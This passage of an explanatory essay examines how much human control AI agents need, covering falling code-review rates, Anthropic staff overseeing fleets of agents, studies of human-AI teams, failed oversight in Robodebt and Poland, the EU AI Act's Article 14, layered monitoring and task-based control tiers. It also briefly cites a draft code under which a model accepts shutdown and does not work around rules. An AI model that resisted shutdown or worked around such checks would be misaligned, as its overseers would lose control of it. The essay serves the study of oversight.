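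*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source code from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI use were reviewed by a second person, and the review rate for those with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people caused it.

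Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in common use, to below 30 percent. This group worked with less review than others from the start, and agents seem to have widened the difference.

Automated review doesn't free people from checking either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* found that 89 percent of developers checked whether the AI's comments on a change were valid, which is itself a kind of review. The survey found no support for the idea that AI review solves the problem of too much AI-written code. Interviews suggested that teams adopt AI review because they are already overloaded.

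### An army of agents

Anthropic's staff use agents more heavily than almost anyone. The company's own study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. It concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

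Reading everything agents produce would take far longer in some departments than in others. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's commentary on the report, lists the hours a person would need to read one week of agent output at 250 words a minute: 12 in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a full 40-hour week reading would get through less than a tenth of that output.

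Much of that text probably isn't worth reading, since an agent's output includes routine notes and intermediate attempts. Given these figures, a person can't read everything before deciding, so engineers at Anthropic have to choose what to look at or have software choose for them.

Staff have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor their agents. Hochstein highlights an agent that sorts other agents' requests and one that reviews another's output. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent. These figures measure sessions, not working hours, so they don't show how much of the week people spend managing agents.

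Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that in Claude sessions where people had many agents, the agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time waiting for a person. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, where people had one agent, they spent 78 percent of the time waiting for it. An idle agent costs far less than an idle engineer, and Hochstein points out that the Anthropic report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't matter, letting them wait may be a sensible way to protect the operator's attention.

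A queue is a bigger problem when the operator can't tell which request to answer first. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as a child who is bleeding. The operator has to open every request to find the serious one, and so is interrupted even by questions that could have waited.

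## Does more human control mean less risk to society?

The checking schedule that takes an operator the least time can still be too infrequent to protect other people. The calculations in the previous section covered the time an operator spends on checks and repairs. But when an agent pays the wrong person, or an algorithm refuses a valid welfare claim, much of the loss falls on people who had no say in how often anyone checked.

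There are four common arguments that human control reduces risk to society. A person can catch an error before it does damage. A process that has to wait for a person does harm more slowly. A person may know something about the situation that the software doesn't. And if things go wrong, there is someone to hold responsible. Each argument is plausible but depends on what the person can see, how much time they have and whose interests they serve.

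### Who pays for checking and who pays for mistakes

Suppose an operator takes one minute to check an operation and values that minute at 50 cents. One operation in 1,000 contains a serious error, and a check catches half of these errors. If an error costs the operator $100, each check saves them 5 cents on average, so they have no selfish reason to do it. If the same error also costs other people $1,900, each check saves $1 in total on average, twice the value of the operator's time.

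Liability, contracts and reputation can shift some of that loss back to the operator, and many people take care even without these incentives. But an operator who never hears about the harm can't learn from it, and an employee may feel more loyalty to the company than to strangers. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a study of hiring and lending that included experiments with 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from an AI system that reduced bias, and others from one that didn't. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Giving these professionals more control would not by itself have protected the applicants.

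### How a rare error becomes common

Payment errors can add up like the misleading emails in the first section. If an AI agent sends one payment in 100,000 to the wrong person, a user who makes five payments a week would see an error about once every 385 years. With 20 million such users, the agent would misdirect 52,000 of their 5.2 billion payments each year.

The errors may also come in clusters, because everyone who uses the same AI model is exposed to the same faults, while people make different mistakes at different times. If an update causes the agent to misread one supplier's invoices, thousands of customers could lose money on the same morning, and each would see only one wrong payment.

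Even so, it would be wasteful for every user to check every payment. At ten seconds each, the checks would take 14.4 million hours a year. If they caught half the errors, that would be about 560 hours of checking for each error caught. If payments to new recipients made up 5 percent of the total but contained 80 percent of the errors, checking only those would take about 720,000 hours and catch 20,800 errors, or about 35 hours per error. That might be worthwhile for large payments, though not for a $10 transfer. Users are part of society too, so the time they lose to extra checks can outweigh the harm those checks prevent.

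### Does adding a person improve the result?

People miss many of an agent's errors when they have to approve its actions, and they can also add errors by overruling an AI system when it is right. To measure the overall effect, researchers compare the performance of the human and AI together to that of the AI alone.

The best-known comparison, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

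People and AI working together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. One set of experiments in the review produced both results with the same design.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

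Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. If that is right, a person's final say becomes less useful as AI systems overtake people at more tasks.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their review for generative AI, using AI agents for the searching and data extraction. They report 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (by 0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. Combinations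 did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

Some newer studies are more favourable to combining people and AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, outperformed GPT-4o alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of people and AI models did better than either alone because they made different errors, which cancelled out. An operator who reads and approves an agent's proposal doesn't add a separate judgement like this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in the 2024 review and found tentative signs that combinations did better when people learned how their decisions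 had turned out. Most of the experiments didn't give people this feedback, and most approval prompts don't either.

Average performance also differs from risk. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions, including 100 small errors that each do one unit of harm and two severe errors that each do 500. A reviewer catches half of each kind but adds 150 small errors by wrongly overruling the system. The number of errors rises from 102 to 201, while total harm falls from 1,100 units to 700.

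| | AI alone | AI with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors | 100 | 200 |
| Severe errors | 2 | 1 |
| Share of correct decisions | 98.98% | 97.99% |
| Total harm | 1,100 | 700 |

The reviewer makes the decisions less accurate but still prevents more than a third of the harm. An experiment with a few hundred decisions would probably contain no severe errors, so it would show only the loss of accuracy. The pooled studies are therefore good evidence against adding a person to improve routine decisions, but weak evidence about rare disasters.

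### Slowing things down and knowing the context

Requiring a person to approve each operation limits how fast harm can occur, even if that person reads nothing. Suppose a faulty agent sends a false payment demand to one customer every second, and the first complaint arrives after 20 minutes. By then, 1,200 people have received a demand. If someone took ten seconds to approve each demand, the number would be 120. But a technical limit of six messages a minute would have the same effect without using anyone's time. Slow approval also does harm when it delays operations that people need, such as benefit payments.

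Software is less able to replace a person's knowledge of the situation. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare claimant whose income records conflict, or whose hardship no document shows. A caseworker can ask the claimant to explain, while an algorithm may apply its usual criteria without detecting that the case is unusual.

The caseworker also needs the freedom to act on what they learn. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers were allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

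Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian system later known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, and they had the knowledge and power to stop wrongful ones. But their employer set targets that rewarded issuing more notices, and many staff processed them without a proper review.

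### Green's argument and a reply

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. The evidence suggested that people can't do what these policies expect. The policies also helped to legitimise faulty systems, because an agency could adopt one without fixing it and point to the official who signed each decision. Such oversight gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid blame. In *Green*, a university news item, Hindi (2025) quotes him describing the reviewers as often "on a tight schedule", with many cases to get through.

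Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review both.

One reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, lists several others. A person can take over when a system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, and answer for the outcome. Someone who loses their benefits may want an official to listen and explain the decision, even if that official is no more accurate than the software.

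But these roles don't all require a person to approve every decision. An official who hears appeals can give reasons and correct mistakes afterwards. The right to contest a decision lets the affected person intervene, and that person has a strong motive to do so and often knows facts that the reviewer lacks. Still, people who are ill, frightened or unaware that software was involved may never appeal, and an appeal may succeed only after the person has missed the rent.

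Holding a person accountable also works only if they had a real chance to prevent the harm. Otherwise they mainly absorb the blame. The EDPS suggests that when a controller misses an alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle, rather than why the controller didn't stop the accident.

Green and his critics disagree less than they first appear to. Crootof and colleagues also object to "carelessly placing a human in the loop", and want lawmakers to regulate the person and machine together. They differ from Green mainly on the value of a reviewer who catches few errors. When a decision affects someone's rights, an official who can explain and reverse it seems worth keeping, but the agency shouldn't treat having that official as proof that the system is safe.

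### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. An email assistant usually doesn't count as high-risk.

Under the main rule in INNOQ's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

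Most of these are powers of intervention. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop could satisfy it. The exception is biometric identification, such as matching a face from a security camera. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that nobody may act on a match until two qualified people have separately verified it, with some exemptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second independent check helps, but if each person caught only 13.6 percent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the two together would catch about 25 percent.

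The duty to keep overseers "aware" of automation bias also looks like a weak safeguard. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had trained in evaluating AI output but still did worse when the advice contained errors.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect from August 2026, but lawmakers amended the act this year. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the rules for the listed uses, such as hiring and public benefits, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. EU data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions, and a right to contest the outcome.

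The EDPS is more specific. It draws on earlier research to name four conditions for real oversight, and its examples suggest what can happen when one is missing.

| Condition | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|
| The overseer has the means to intervene | Polish job advisers could change a category on paper but had little opportunity to do so |
| The overseer has the information to judge the output | Doctors using IBM's Watson for Oncology often didn't understand its workings well enough to challenge its cancer treatment advice |
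| The overseer has the authority to override the system | An advisory group for the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 had no power to change how officials used it |
| The overseer's intentions fit the role | Robodebt staff had targets for the number of debt notices |

A stop button provides only the first of these. An organisation could buy a system that complies with Article 14 and then give its overseers too many cases or reward them for speed, so the EDPS also asks for enough time, training, regular outside audits, and protection for staff who override the system. It suggests keeping reviewers alert as airports do, with software that adds images of fictional weapons to the X-ray screen at random and tells screeners whether they spotted them.

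### Oversight at several levels of an organisation

A reviewer who sees one case at a time can't detect a pattern across thousands. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into at least three layers and illustrates them with an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans.

| Layer | Who watches | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist who reads the scan | Correct the report for this patient |
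| Systemic | Developers or safety officers who track results over weeks | Retrain the system, redesign it or change how people use it |
| Compliance | A compliance officer who checks legal and contractual duties | Require the hospital or developer to fix the system |

The layers have to share information. Suppose the tool misses a bleed in one of every 1,000 scans, and nearly all the misses come from one type of scanner. A radiologist who reads 2,000 scans a year would see about two misses and might blame chance. Across 100,000 scans there would be about 100, and a safety officer could see that nearly all came from that type of scanner. But the officer can see this only if radiologists record their corrections, and the hospital benefits only if someone has the authority to suspend the tool for those scanners.

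Systemic oversight also takes less human effort per operation, since nobody has to interrupt each one. But it usually works by learning from harm that has already happened, so only the radiologist can act in time to help the patients with the first missed bleeds.

Gaube and colleagues turned the layers into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. These exercises show that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but they don't test whether using it reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues also warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several AI agents interact, and that such systems may need technical limits set in advance.

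### Three positions on how much to delegate

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two other researchers at the AI company Hugging Face ranked agents by how much control people give up, from software that merely processes a request to an agent that writes and runs new code by itself. They argued mainly that risks to people grow with each step, because every power the user hands over is one more thing that can go wrong without a person to stop it. They supported partially autonomous agents but opposed fully autonomous ones.

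One of their examples was a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack and staff identified the error by checking other warning systems. This is a strong case for keeping people in control of decisions that could kill millions. It also shows that those people needed a separate source of information and a reason to doubt the first. However, someone who approves an agent's actions often has only the agent's own account of them.

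The claim that risk always rises with autonomy is harder to defend for everyday work. In Anthropic's experiment, automated review blocked far more dangerous commands than people did, so handing approval to a model can sometimes reduce risk. Mitchell and her co-authors could reply that a reviewing model might fail for all its users at once, and that someone still has to notice when it does.

THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This protects other people, but the operator loses the finished work. A model could still follow the draft while sending a thousand emails that nobody approved. Microsoft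 hasn't yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Anthropic considers automated review suitable for most of a coding agent's actions, but recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This fits the evidence on human attention better than a rule that people must approve everything. Its weakness is that users decide what counts as high-stakes, and they have less reason to worry about harm to others than about harm to themselves.

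The three positions are often compatible. An agent could accept shutdown, leave routine approvals to software and still need a person's consent to change a live database. The positions conflict over whether people only need the power to step in or must regularly use it. Having that power may be enough when someone can reverse the operation, but it does little good for irreversible operations unless a person uses it beforehand.

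### Matching control to the task

There are several methods for choosing a level of human control based on these considerations. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, rates each task on four points: how well-defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how bad an error would be, and how well the AI has performed on that type of task. A table then assigns the task to one of four tiers based on these ratings.

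| Tier | What the AI does | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supports a person who does the work | Everything, as part of doing it |
| 2 | Produces the result | Every result before delivery |
| 3 | Produces and delivers the result | A sample afterwards, starting at 20 percent |
| 4 | Works independently within set limits | Exceptions, with periodic audits |

For the most sensitive work, the table keeps AI out altogether. Whatever the tier, a named person remains accountable for the result.

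Bara recommends at least three work cycles before an AI system moves from tier 1 to tier 2, five more before tier 3 and eight more before tier 4. In a team with two-week cycles, reaching tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks. A single critical error moves the system back down immediately, and any team member can demand this without formal approval. Making it harder to move up than down is sensible, because a team under pressure will be tempted to check less. Bara hasn't tested the method in real teams and describes the thresholds as estimates.

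A clean record is also weak evidence of safety at scale unless it is very long. If a system completes n operations without an error, we can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that an agent misdirects fewer than one payment in 100,000, someone would need about 300,000 correct payments in a row. A user who makes five a week would need over 1,100 years, so their own experience can show only that the agent is usually reliable. A company with millions of users could pool enough records within a day, though it would still have to establish that each payment was correct.

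Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, base the AI's role on a task's risk and complexity instead. AI can work alone on simple, low-risk tasks, where errors are easy to reverse. As tasks become more complex, AI becomes a partner. For complex, high-risk tasks, a person leads and the AI criticises the person's reasoning. Afroogh and colleagues see no justification for excluding AI completely, so they disagree with Bara about the most sensitive decisions.

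Neither method treats reversibility separately, although it determines whether a later check can still prevent harm. The table below adds reversibility to the other considerations and applies them all to three tasks. The last row is a judgment based on all of them.

| | Moving a meeting | Paying an invoice | Deciding a welfare claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes for others | A few lost minutes | A supplier goes unpaid, or a thief gets the money | Someone can't pay for rent or food |
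| Reversibility | Easy until people have changed their plans | Often difficult once the money has left | Officials can pay later, but can't undo an eviction |
| Ease of checking | A glance at the calendar | A comparison with the order and known bank details | A full file, and perhaps a conversation |
| Proof of reliability | Builds up quickly, because people complain | Builds up slowly, because fraud is rare | Hard to obtain, because many people don't appeal |
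| Tier under Bara's method | 3 or 4 | 2, or 3 for small routine payments | 1, or no AI |
| Suggested control | AI acts, people can undo | Standing rule for regular bills, approval for the rest | A caseworker decides, and the claimant can appeal |

Rescheduling the meeting needs little human control if everyone involved can easily move it back. It needs more if the meeting is a job interview or a medical appointment, so the kind of operation alone doesn't determine how much control is needed.

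Reversibility needs its own row, as Bara's tier 3 shows for the invoice. A team that checks a 20 percent sample of payments afterwards will miss four out of five errors and may find the fifth after the money has gone. A better rule would let the agent pay regular suppliers up to a fixed amount and require approval for a new recipient, changed bank details or an unusually large sum. Afroogh and colleagues similarly class basic financial transactions as intermediate risk and recommend built-in safeguards with human oversight.

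The welfare claim is the hardest of the three because its errors are serious and difficult to see. An agency could let software gather documents, point out missing evidence and question a caseworker's draft refusal, while the caseworker makes the decision and explains it. It could also let software grant only the clearest claims and never refuse one, which would give caseworkers more time for the people who stand to lose most. Claimants would still face some risk, because an agency that grants a payment by mistake can demand the money back years later.
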